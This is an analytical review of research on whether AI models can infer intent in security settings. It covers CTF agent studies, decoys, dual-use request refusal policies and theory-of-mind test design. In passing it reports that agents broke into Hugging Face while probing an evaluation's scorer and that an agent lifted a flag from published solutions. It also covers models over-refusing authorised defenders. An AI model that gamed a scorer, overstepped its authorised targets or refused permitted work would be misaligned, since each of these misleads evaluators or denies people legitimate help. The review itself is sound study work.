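Memory accounted for few of the unsupported flags. The flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it in 151 cases, and the agent had recalled it or looked it up in only 17. In one of the clearest cases of recall, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to analyse, but it called the puzzle "well-known" and produced the right flag. However, if a model remembers how to solve a puzzle and then carries out the attack, the system credits it with an attack, so memory may contribute to many more than 17 of the solutions.

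### Detecting flaws in rewritten code

Models look less robust when they have to judge whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors get worse when someone renames variables, reorders the code or changes its formatting. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), the most damaging edit, which negated a branch's condition while preserving the program's meaning, lowered performance by 15.8% on average. One model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average across the edits. Outside security, *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) found that models often changed their predictions about general code after edits that preserved its meaning.

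Training a model to explain its reasoning seems to make its vulnerability detection more robust. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five small models to detect vulnerabilities, then edited the code without changing its meaning. Models that had learned to give only a verdict lost 3.86 to 7.21 F1 points on the edited code, while those that had learned to write out their reasoning first mostly lost no more than 1.12.

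However, a model can give stable answers and still miss the flaw. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. After training on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, the version of Llama 3.1 8B that gave only a verdict flagged 97.0% of the vulnerable functions and 94.4% of the repaired ones. The version that wrote out its reasoning flagged 69.4% and 64.6%. Repairing the flaw had little effect on either version's verdicts. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a similar problem in large general-purpose models, which rarely judge both functions in such a pair correctly. A good test therefore needs edits that should change the answer as well as edits that shouldn't.

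It isn't clear why the Evolve-CTF agents coped much better than detectors with renaming and added code. The agents could run the program and check their ideas, while a detector typically reads the code and gives one verdict. Evolve-CTF also used easy puzzles and mostly much larger models. In both kinds of test, the right answer depends on what the code does, regardless of what its author intended.

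### What the designer had in mind

A puzzle does involve one person's intention, the designer's. The designer usually has a particular solution in mind and provides what the solver needs to find it. A solver can therefore infer, for example, that a solution exists, that an odd line is probably a clue, and that the encryption program in Dynastic is there because the solution depends on it. None of these assumptions is safe on a real company's network.

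Solving a puzzle in the intended way is poor evidence that a model has made such inferences, because there may be no other way to solve it. Using a shortcut isn't evidence that the model hasn't made them. In one run that Milner and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack. It found the organisers' solution online and took the flag from there, so it used a shortcut while having a written explanation of the intended steps.

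The judges looked for any real attack because the researchers had no reference solutions. The study therefore doesn't quite measure whether agents follow the designer's plan, although it often refers to the "intended" exploit. Recognizing a real attack still requires attention to the whole sequence of events. A simple keyword check on the command that revealed the flag picked out 28.2% of the flags obtained by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. For example, the command `strings`, which prints the readable text in a program, may be part of a careful analysis or may just happen to reveal the flag.

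A more direct test would give the model a puzzle with two working solutions and ask which one the designer intended. Researchers could then change the information about the designer, for example by saying that the puzzle came from a beginners' course, and see whether the model's answer changes appropriately.

AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer, which they wrongly believed would check that they had captured the flag in the intended way. This suggests that they were reasoning about what the evaluation's designers wanted. But the incident doesn't test that ability, because the agents had read a paper about the evaluation and nobody varied the designers'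 intentions to see whether the agents' beliefs changed too.

### Decoys and misleading clues

If a designer wants to mislead the solver, working out that intention becomes useful. Evolve-CTF hardly tests this. Honarvar and colleagues describe the comments they added as misleading, but the comments are general remarks or nonsense placed at random, and none is meant to lead the solver to a particular wrong answer.

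In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted decoys in real software that agents were searching for vulnerabilities. Each decoy looks like a route from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, but a condition that no input can meet blocks the route. For example, it may require a number whose square leaves a certain remainder when divided by *N*. If *N* is 15, no square leaves the remainder 2, which anyone can check by trying 15 numbers. If *N* is the product of two very large secret primes, the defender can still prove that no solution exists, but this is a very hard mathematical problem for anyone else.

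Across five models, the decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities that agents found within the same budget by 38.7% to 60.4%. An agent warned that there might be decoys changed its search strategy, but still found 37.2% fewer than an agent given the same warning when there were no decoys. This is only weak evidence that the agents failed to understand the defender's intention, because an agent could correctly suspect a trap and still be unable to tell which code was the trap. If it skipped everything suspicious, it would miss real vulnerabilities too.

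Ignoring a decoy is also hard to interpret. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a small simulated service with fake files and a real leaked key. In the two sessions with decoys, the agent found the key, used it to export the records, and never requested a fake file. It may have had no reason to look further. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one that raised an alarm, another agent used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions.

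In a later trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key also used the fake one. If legitimate agents do this too, the use of a fake key is weaker evidence of an intruder. But Ghifiardi ran only one trial of this kind with that model, and all the models were small, so it's impossible to say how common the behaviour is.

Some attacking agents try to identify decoys for themselves. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) mentions an experiment in which agents could skip machines they suspected of being honeypots. Testing whether this involves reasoning about the defender would require removing the technical signs that give a honeypot away and leaving only evidence of why someone might have set it up.

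### Why better solvers don't settle the question

Agents are now good at many of these puzzles. The six models in Milner and colleagues' study recovered the flag in about three-quarters of the usable runs, and *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites recent systems whose solve rates would place them in the upper half of a live competition. Results vary widely by type of puzzle. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the best of ten models completed an average of 35% of the checkpoints in ten more realistic challenges. The models did worst when they had to find something in a non-standard way or adapt over a long task.

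A perfect score wouldn't show whether a model can infer an actor's intention, because the solver is told its own goal and doesn't need to work out anyone else's motive. Skill at puzzles could still help. To judge how likely a series of events would be if the actor were planning a theft, an observer has to know which steps a theft requires, and a strong solver probably does. The observer also has to know how often people take the same steps for legitimate reasons. A model can learn little about this from CTFs, because everyone who attacks the target has permission.

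## Judging the motives of someone who asks for help

Outside CTFs, a model that receives a request for attack code can't assume that the requester has permission to attack anything. An *exploit* is a program or input that takes advantage of a particular weakness. The same exploit can help a company check that its repair works or help a thief break into companies that haven't made the repair. Security specialists call requests like this *dual-use*. When OpenAI introduced a verification scheme for security work in February 2026, it gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could precede either a repair or a break-in. In these cases the security event is the request itself, and the model has to decide how much to help without knowing what the requester will do with the answer.

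### What the evidence is worth

The content of a request is some evidence of motive, because attackers and defenders don't ask for the same things equally often. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two requests for a way to run software automatically, one at login on a Windows computer and the other whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts. ATT&CK classifies both under the same technique, but the paper rates the Windows request as "quite common" among legitimate users and the Meraki request as "quite uncommon".

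A stated purpose is weaker evidence because people can easily lie about it. Suppose 2% of the people who send a certain request want to attack someone. The table shows, with invented numbers, how one more piece of evidence should change that figure under Bayes' rule.

| Further evidence | Attackers who would supply it | Defenders who would supply it | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
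| None | | | 2% |
| "I'm authorised to do this" | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| The same claim, if attackers make it more often | 60% | 30% | about 4% |
| An openly harmful purpose | 1% | 0.01% | about 67% |
| A passed identity check | 1% | 40% | about 0.05% |

If attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders do, because they need to appear legitimate, the claim should make the model more suspicious. An admission of harmful purpose is much stronger evidence, since few people other than novelists, testers and jokers claim a bad motive they don't have. An identity check is useful only if attackers rarely pass it.

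Conversation history is probably stronger evidence of a person's intentions than a single claim, but weaker than an independent check. Someone who discusses a server repair for an hour gives the model many details that should fit together, and a false story gets harder to keep up as the conversation goes on. However, models don't always use this evidence. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test built on conversations about images, found that models often answered early harmless questions well but didn't adjust when the conversation turned dangerous. Some refused an unsafe request but seemed to forget about it a few turns later. The benchmark scores the safety of the answers, so it can't show whether these models had misjudged the person's intentions or had never assessed them.

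### Alarming words

Research on mistaken refusals goes back to XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 250 safe requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A model that refuses the Python question has reacted to the word "kill". Stopping a program and killing a person are different acts, so a model can pass this test by understanding what the requester is asking for, without working out why.

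Datasets of harmful requests have a related problem, because their wording often gives away the label. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) audited two of the most widely used, AdvBench and HarmBench. Phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught" recur, although real attackers have good reason to avoid them. The requests are also repetitive. At one similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. When Golchin and Wetter removed the obvious cues but kept the harmful purpose, ten models that had refused almost all the AdvBench requests answered most of the rewritten versions, although the rewriting changed more than vocabulary. A high refusal rate on the original requests is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise a bad motive.

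*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study of legitimate defenders. It analysed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so all the requesters were authorised defenders. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The researchers searched the requests for 11 terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for signs of authorisation such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side.

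| Requests compared | Refused |
|---|---|
| With one of the 11 terms / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| With a term and a sign of authorisation / with a term only | 50.0% / 28.7% |

The published percentages imply that the striking 50% figure in the last row is based on only about ten of the roughly 120 conversations that contained one of the terms.

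The study's method of counting refusals is a bigger problem. A program searched each response for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which could easily appear in a complete and helpful explanation of a suspicious file. This would probably inflate the count most for requests about malware and exploits, and so exaggerate the effect of the alarming words. In a check on 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. The difference between requests with and without alarming words may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

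Campbell and colleagues say that models refused requests with the terms at 2.72 times the rate of "semantically equivalent" ones. But these were different requests, and those that mention a payload may also ask for riskier things. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the signs of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, models don't always answer the same request in the same way, so some of the refused requests might have been answered on a second attempt without any rewriting. The paper doesn't compare the rewritten requests with unchanged requests that were sent again.

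Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given only the 11 terms and the signs of authorisation scored 0.572. One given an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the whole text, scored 0.827, so the models were reacting to more than a short list of words. The paper concludes that they respond to similarity to harmful content rather than reasoning about intent. This doesn't follow, because the text would also predict refusals if the models inferred motive from it. Separating the two explanations would require requests from attackers, which the study doesn't include.

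The models were wrong to treat these students' claims of authorisation as suspicious, but for the same reason, it isn't clear that treating the public's claims this way would be wrong. That depends on how often attackers make the same claim, which is the third row of the earlier table.

### The same task with a different purpose

Models respond strongly to an openly harmful purpose. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which tests whether models notice dangers in a combination of image and text, GPT-5.1 failed on 34.5% of the original questions and on 1.5% after the researchers rewrote them with explicit malice. The test measures whether a model spots a hazard, and the model doesn't have to infer a motive once the malice is written down. Linder and colleagues report that three frontier models refused a request to collect credentials from a company's cloud storage and delete the logs, then complied when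 only the introduction was different. They consider this inconsistent because the actions were identical, but an admission of bad intent is good evidence, and a model that judges intentions should respond to it. It is more worrying that the models complied at all, because a wish to delete the logs is itself evidence of an attacker.

A fairer test would vary only the purpose, across many tasks. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. Four paraphrases of each ambiguous version bring the total to 805 requests. The tasks cover seven kinds of harm, including breaking into computer systems. Twenty models answered the requests, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded every answer for harmfulness and helpfulness.

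The paper's main measure, Triplet Safety, is the share of tasks on which a model gave a safe answer to all three versions. Every model scored lower on it than on the average safety of its answers, and Uppaal and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency across intents. Some of the gap is arithmetic, because a model that is safe 80% of the time on each version, with unrelated errors, will be safe on all three only 51% of the time. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the measure doesn't show whether a model adjusts its help to the purpose of the request.

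The paraphrases are more informative because the five wordings of an ambiguous request mean the same thing and leave the purpose equally open, so the answers should be about equally safe. On average, models gave safe answers to all five wordings in 53% of cases, unsafe answers to all five in 21%, and a mixture in 25%. In the mixed cases, something other than purpose affected whether the answer was safe. Some of this variation could be random, since many of the models don't give identical answers when asked the same thing twice.

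Grading is also less reliable for ambiguous requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the grader's average error compared with human ratings was 0.78 for these requests, against 0.17 for benign and 0.21 for malicious ones. The human raters also disagreed more about the ambiguous requests. A more fundamental limitation is that GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, so the "intent" of each is whatever its text conveys, and no requester is lying. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model takes a purpose into account, but not whether it can tell a true purpose from a false one.

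### Should a model judge intent at all?

Campbell and colleagues think a model should consider why someone is asking for help. Defenders have to talk about attacks, so a safeguard that reacts to requests because they look like an attacker's will keep obstructing them. They want developers to train models on past mistaken refusals and to use more of the conversation to work out what the requester wants. They are especially concerned about automated defenders, which can't rephrase a question or call a colleague when a model refuses.

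Linder and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request because malicious users hide it. Their framework ignores the stated purpose and rates five features of the content:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise it takes
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

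An organisation then chooses its own policy. The strictest example in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Experts gave these ratings and sometimes disagreed. The paper does not measure how many attackers and defenders each policy would turn away.

OpenAI's version of this position focuses on the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, although both asked for the same information. The paper calls the refused version more explicitly malicious, but neither version states a purpose, so the example suggests that o3 was reacting to phrasing.

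For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is the helpfulness of the answer and *s* its safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed exploit might be very helpful but have a safety of 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe but earns little. A general explanation of how to find and repair the weakness can score well on both. The threshold for harm is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier.

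On a set of about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, GPT-5 answered the ambiguous ones safely 9 percentage points more often than o3 did. On a separate set, human reviewers found GPT-5's answers more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32%. OpenAI was evaluating its own product. GPT-5 was also a stronger model in other ways, but a comparison that varied only the safety training showed a similar pattern. The policy still takes intent into account. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that it would give to anyone else. This exception makes sense because such an admission is strong evidence of what the person intends.

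The two positions are closer than they look. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who send a certain request would misuse the answer, that an honest requester gains a benefit *B*, and that a misuse does harm *H*. In a simplified version of the trade-off, helping is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*.

A content-based policy still has to estimate *q*, but it makes one estimate for everyone who sends the same request instead of judging each individual. Linder and colleagues accept that rare requests are a weak sign of malice, and they suggest adding an estimate of how often attackers make each request. The ratio of attackers' requests to defenders' requests would then be the odds that the requester is an attacker. When *q* is 2%, helping is worthwhile as long as the harm is less than 49 times the benefit. For some exploits the harm probably exceeds that, so the policy has to refuse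 the honest 98% as well.

Supporters of verified access would lower *q* by finding out who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) takes this position and cites a commercial identity check that starts at $2. In the invented example, passing a check reduces *q* to 0.05%, so helping would be worthwhile even if the potential harm were almost 2,000 times the benefit. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving toward verified access and away from restricting what its models can do, and that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

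OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples in which the response to a request depends on how closely the user has been vetted. An ordinary user who asks for an exploit for a published weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, gets a refusal or safer alternatives. A verified defender who sends the same words gets a working exploit. If the defender then asks to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for more closely vetted users, goes ahead. OpenAI chose these examples and doesn't report how often each outcome occurs.

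Knowing someone's name and employer does not establish their motive, though. The departing employee from the start of this reference works for a real company and would pass the check. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also have to describe their security work. This is another stated purpose, but Anthropic can check it, trace later misuse to an account and withdraw access, so lying now has consequences. Anthropic also keeps data to look for misuse by approved users. It can therefore infer intent partly from a long record of behaviour, which is better evidence than a single request.

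Verification is also slow and leaves people out. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, which is too slow for a student team whose server is under attack. Individuals can get only one of the three levels of access, and Anthropic may turn away organisations whose identity it can't confirm. Campbell and colleagues would have more reason to welcome verification for automated defenders, since an organisation's approval can cover software that can't justify its own requests. They note that authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable, and they want models to take it into account.

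The companies combine the approaches. OpenAI's verified users still can't get help with stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. Under an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic blocked ransomware development and mass data theft by default, and users couldn't get an exemption through an ordinary application. Approved users could get help with dual-use work such as exploiting weaknesses. Linder and colleagues also propose different rules for different levels of verification. They concede that judging each request separately can miss a harmful project spread over many requests, which is the best argument for keeping some judgement of intent over time.

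### Why a refusal says little about motive

The inequality above also explains why refusals are hard to interpret. If the possible harm is 1,000 times the benefit, a model should refuse even when it estimates a 99% chance that the requester is honest. If the harm is trivial, it should help even when it estimates that the requester is very likely dishonest. Two models could therefore make the same estimate and respond differently because their developers weigh the harm differently. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive. When that model answers a request that GPT-5.5 declines, there is no reason to think it rates the requester as more likely to be honest.

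OpenAI and Anthropic both run separate classifiers that can block a request, so the model doesn't always decide whether to help. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns developers that its automated detection may mistake legitimate work for misuse and send the request to an older model, GPT-5.2. A researcher who counts refusals from outside may therefore be measuring the classifier's decisions rather than the model's.

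Even when the model does decide, its answer may not match its own judgement. Uppaal and colleagues took the ambiguous requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the same model how someone should respond to them. Models often replied that the right response was a limited answer or a refusal. GPT-5.4, notably, could recognise that the request called for caution, but its original answer had still included unsafe detail. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) found a similar gap when new facts changed which action was safe. Ten of eleven models understood the new facts perfectly, yet they often stuck with the action that only looked safe. Evidence from inside models also suggests that they represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

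One of these studies tested whether the models knew how to respond, and the other tested whether they had understood a situation. Neither included questions about the requester's motive. A model could answer both kinds of question correctly by considering only what might go wrong, without assessing who was asking or why.

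## Behavioural tests that separate intention from pattern

An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on the actor's purpose by using *minimal pairs*, which are test items that differ only in the one fact that should change the answer. None of the log studies described above used minimal pairs to test for intention. Psychologists have long used similar tests to study when children begin to understand other people's thoughts, and researchers have adapted them for language models since 2023. Their work includes several mistakes that a security test should avoid.

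### Building the test

The command `net localgroup administrators` lists the accounts that have administrator rights on the machine where it runs. An experimenter could write two short logs that both contain this command and differ only in what the person has just opened, an audit checklist in one and a file of stolen passwords in the other. The event is the same, but the likely goal is different. The logs should differ in something the person did rather than in a stated aim, because a model doesn't need to infer an aim it has been given.

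The experimenter then keeps the intention fixed and changes the wording. They can substitute the PowerShell command for the same list, `Get-LocalGroupMember Administrators`, or reorder the log's fields. The model's answers should not change, as long as auditors are as likely as intruders to use each version.

A label alone leaves too much room for shortcuts, so the model should also answer these questions about each log:

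- What will this person do next? An auditor would probably save the list with the audit records, while an intruder might try to log in to one of the listed accounts.
- What would this person have done if the system had blocked the command? An auditor would probably ask for access, while an intruder might look for another tool.
- How probable is it that this person is carrying out an audit? The answer should follow the Bayesian standard described earlier.

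All the answers should fit the same goal. Each question needs its own conversation, since the model could otherwise make its later answers fit its first. Aoshima and Akiyama also warn that models may refuse a question because of their safety rules, and suggest asking which of two interpretations is more plausible. This would be useful for questions about intruders.

### Two tickets and two servers

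A model could pass the checklist test with the rule "a checklist means an audit". To prevent this, the test must pair the same context with an innocent command in one item and a suspicious command in another. For example, a ticket could authorise an audit of either server A or server B, and the command could run on either server. The command would be suspicious only when it runs on the server that the ticket doesn't cover.

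| | Command runs on A | Command runs on B |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket for A | Covered by the ticket | Not covered |
| Ticket for B | Not covered | Covered by the ticket |

Neither fact predicts the label by itself, because half the cases in every row and every column are covered. Adding up separate evidence from the two facts doesn't work either. Let *t* be 1 if the ticket is for A and −1 if it is for B, and let *s* be 1 or −1 in the same way for the server where the command runs. A linear rule calculates

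score = *b* + *w*·*t* + *v*·*s*

and answers "covered" when the score is positive. To get both covered cases right, *b* + *w* + *v* and *b* − *w* − *v* must both be positive. Their sum is 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. To get the other two cases right, *b* + *w* − *v* and *b* − *w* + *v* must both be negative, and their sum is also 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. No value of *b* satisfies both conditions, so a linear rule gets at most three of the four cases right. The rule "covered only if both are A" gets three.

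However, a model could get all four right by checking whether the same server name appears in the ticket and the command. A one-line program could do that without representing anyone's purpose. The label also records only whether the command was authorised, and a technician who runs it on the wrong server may be snooping or may have made a mistake. The test therefore needs items in which matching names, authorisation and a legitimate intention do not always occur together. In these examples, the technician always has a ticket for A.

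| What the log shows | Names match? | Covered by the ticket? | Probably trying to do the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She runs the command on A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She looks up which server holds the salary files, then runs the command on B | No | No | No |
| She opens a window labelled A, but a fault has connected it to B | No | No | Yes |
| She looks up who gets an alert when somebody copies files from A, then runs the command on A | Yes | Yes | No |

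A model that answers the last column by matching names gets two of the four right, and so does a model that goes by authorisation. Other test items can make name matching harder. The ticket might refer to "the payroll server" while a separate inventory lists B as running payroll, or the log might include a colleague's ticket that names the right server but doesn't apply to this technician. Each clue should also appear with both harmless and harmful intentions, or the model could learn that looking something up always signals harmful intent. For example, the technician might look up who gets the alerts because warning them is part of her ticket.

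### Scoring pairs

Suppose a test consists of minimal pairs, and the two items in each pair have different right answers. A model that gives the same answer to both items in every pair gets one of them right each time. Its item accuracy is 50%, but its *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which both answers are right, is 0%.

With 100 pairs, an item accuracy of 80% means that 40 of the 200 answers are wrong. If each wrong answer is in a different pair, 60 pairs are entirely right. If the wrong answers fall two to a pair, 80 pairs are entirely right. Pair accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and it would be about 64% if the errors were independent. In general, if item accuracy is *a* (at least one half), pair accuracy can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 to *a*.

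For the ticket items, scoring all four cases as a set is better still. In the table below, a pair is two items with the same command and different tickets.

| How the model answers | Items right | Pairs right | Sets of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "covered" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 25% | about 6% |
| "Covered" only if both are A | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| By comparing the names | 100% | 100% | 100% |

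A model that gives the same answer to both items in a pair has probably ignored the changed fact, while one that gets both wrong has reacted to it in the wrong direction. Scores are less precise when there are fewer pairs. With 100 pairs, a pair accuracy of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points.

The probability question needs a different score, based on *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model gives 50 logs a 90% chance of being an audit, about 45 of them should be audits. Some items should contain no evidence favouring either goal, so that the right answer is the base rate.

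### Baselines, experts and new items

Evaluators should also run simple baselines on the test. A classifier that only counts words will score well if certain words appear mainly in one kind of actor's logs. A context-only baseline, in which a model is given everything except the command, should score 50% on the ticket items. If it scores higher, something in the context reveals the answer.

Human experts should answer the items without knowing the intended answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) recommends measuring human performance instead of assuming that people would get everything right. Security experts may well disagree about intentions, as the specialists who labelled PayloadSemBench did at first. Items they disagree on could still be useful for the probability question.

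The items also need to be new and unpublished, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, "training away", in which a company keeps training its model on the questions that testers send it. They compare this to a multiplication program that adds every problem it gets wrong to a table of answers, which raises its scores without making it able to multiply. New items help only until the experimenter has used them, so Hu and colleagues recommend models with openly available weights, which stay the same between tests.

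### What happened to the theory-of-mind tests

The standard test of theory of mind is the *false-belief task*, in which someone acts on a belief that the reader knows is wrong. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 solved about 90% of 40 such tasks. Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* compared this to the performance of a seven-year-old. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the 40 tasks for the study, so that models could not have memorised them.

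The success disappeared with small changes to the story. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) rewrote the popcorn story so that Sam would know what was in the bag, or at least have no reason to expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate".

| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" | Is "chocolate" right? |
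|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | Yes |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | No |
| Sam can't read | 98% | No |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | No |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | No |

A model that gives the same answer to the original and the altered story has a pair accuracy of zero, however well it does on the originals. Ullman also measured a second completion, about what Sam "loves eating". In the transparent-bag version, the most likely word was "popcorn" (58%), so the model's two answers implied different beliefs. An earlier version of the paper reported "chocolate" for this completion too, which Ullman traced to an extra space he had accidentally typed in the story.

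Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program gets 100 easy multiplications right and then completely fails at 213 × 261, it probably memorised the easy answers. This is a good argument against claiming a general ability, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story step by step and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model might miss this and still reason well about beliefs. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on the altered stories, although the models' scores were significantly lower.

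The equivalent in a security test would be a model that fails the ticket items because it doesn't know that `net localgroup` lists the accounts of the machine it runs on. Control questions such as "Which server did the command run on?" can detect this. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a stronger check, in which a separate program tracks the events in each story. The models' scores improved substantially when this was done. Errors that a model still makes when it has a correct account of the events are better evidence that it can't reason about beliefs.

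Kosinski's final version of the study, published in 2024, used much stricter scoring. Each task combined a false-belief story with three control stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. GPT-3.5's low score fits Ullman's results, but GPT-4's score is hard to explain by a habit of always choosing the answer on the label.

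Other results from that period depended on the task and the size of the model. In *ToMBench* (2024), a broader set of tests, people scored 86.1% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, although GPT-4 did better than people on the false-belief task. Aoshima and Akiyama tested small open models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the right answer, so guessing would score 0.5. Every model averaged below 0.6 on false beliefs. The chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 on plain questions about what had happened in a story but only 0.22 on one set of false-belief questions, so poor reading doesn't explain the failure. In one of these stories, a shopper puts a jar of peanut butter in her cart without knowing about a safety recall. A low score means that the model gave a higher probability to her reporting the jar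 to the manager, as if she knew about the recall. In the ticket example with the faulty window, a model that made the same mistake would treat an honest technician as someone who had chosen server B on purpose.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. Their scores on classic false-belief stories were almost perfect. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the models had seen the originals. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions, but earned only seven of those ten marks with its reasoning switched off. The paper concludes that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than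 giving them a new ability.

On the other four questions, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on two. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower on the suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the room. But the summary also fits the simpler explanation that Claude recognised a familiar story and gave the familiar answer. The question is also slightly ambiguous, since someone might glance at the chest before noticing the flower. Answers from people would help to show how much this matters.

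Most of these stories test beliefs, but the same study included a few about intentions. The models got full marks on stories about lies, pretending, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. They scored slightly lower on double bluffs, such as a child hiding in the most obvious place because nobody would expect it. An intruder who plants a clue relies on similar reasoning about what the investigator will think. The study had very few stories of each type, so these scores are only a rough guide.

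In a comparison of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues, larger models were more sensitive to what a story implied about a character's knowledge (cited in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, 2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that simple changes can still disrupt their performance. Models may also do worse when they have to act on what someone believes. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini was consistently poor at choosing suitable actions in simulated everyday situations. It is a small, older model, so newer ones may do better.

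### A defender that estimates what the attacker knows

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to security. One model plays a defender who knows which division, department and team an employee called Diana works in. Another plays an attacker who knows some or none of this and tries to find out the rest by asking questions. The defender has to give false answers without getting caught. If the attacker knows Diana works in Operations, saying she works in Research will make the attacker suspicious. The defender therefore has to work out what the attacker knows, and writes down an estimate before each reply.

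Xiao and colleagues score the defender's estimate of what the attacker knew at the start separately from the deception. They have one model judge extract the estimate, then compare it with the truth. The attacker counts as fooled if it ends the conversation with false information but convinced that it has succeeded.

| Defender | Correctly estimated the attacker's knowledge | Fooled attackers who knew something |
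|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.9% | 34.4% |
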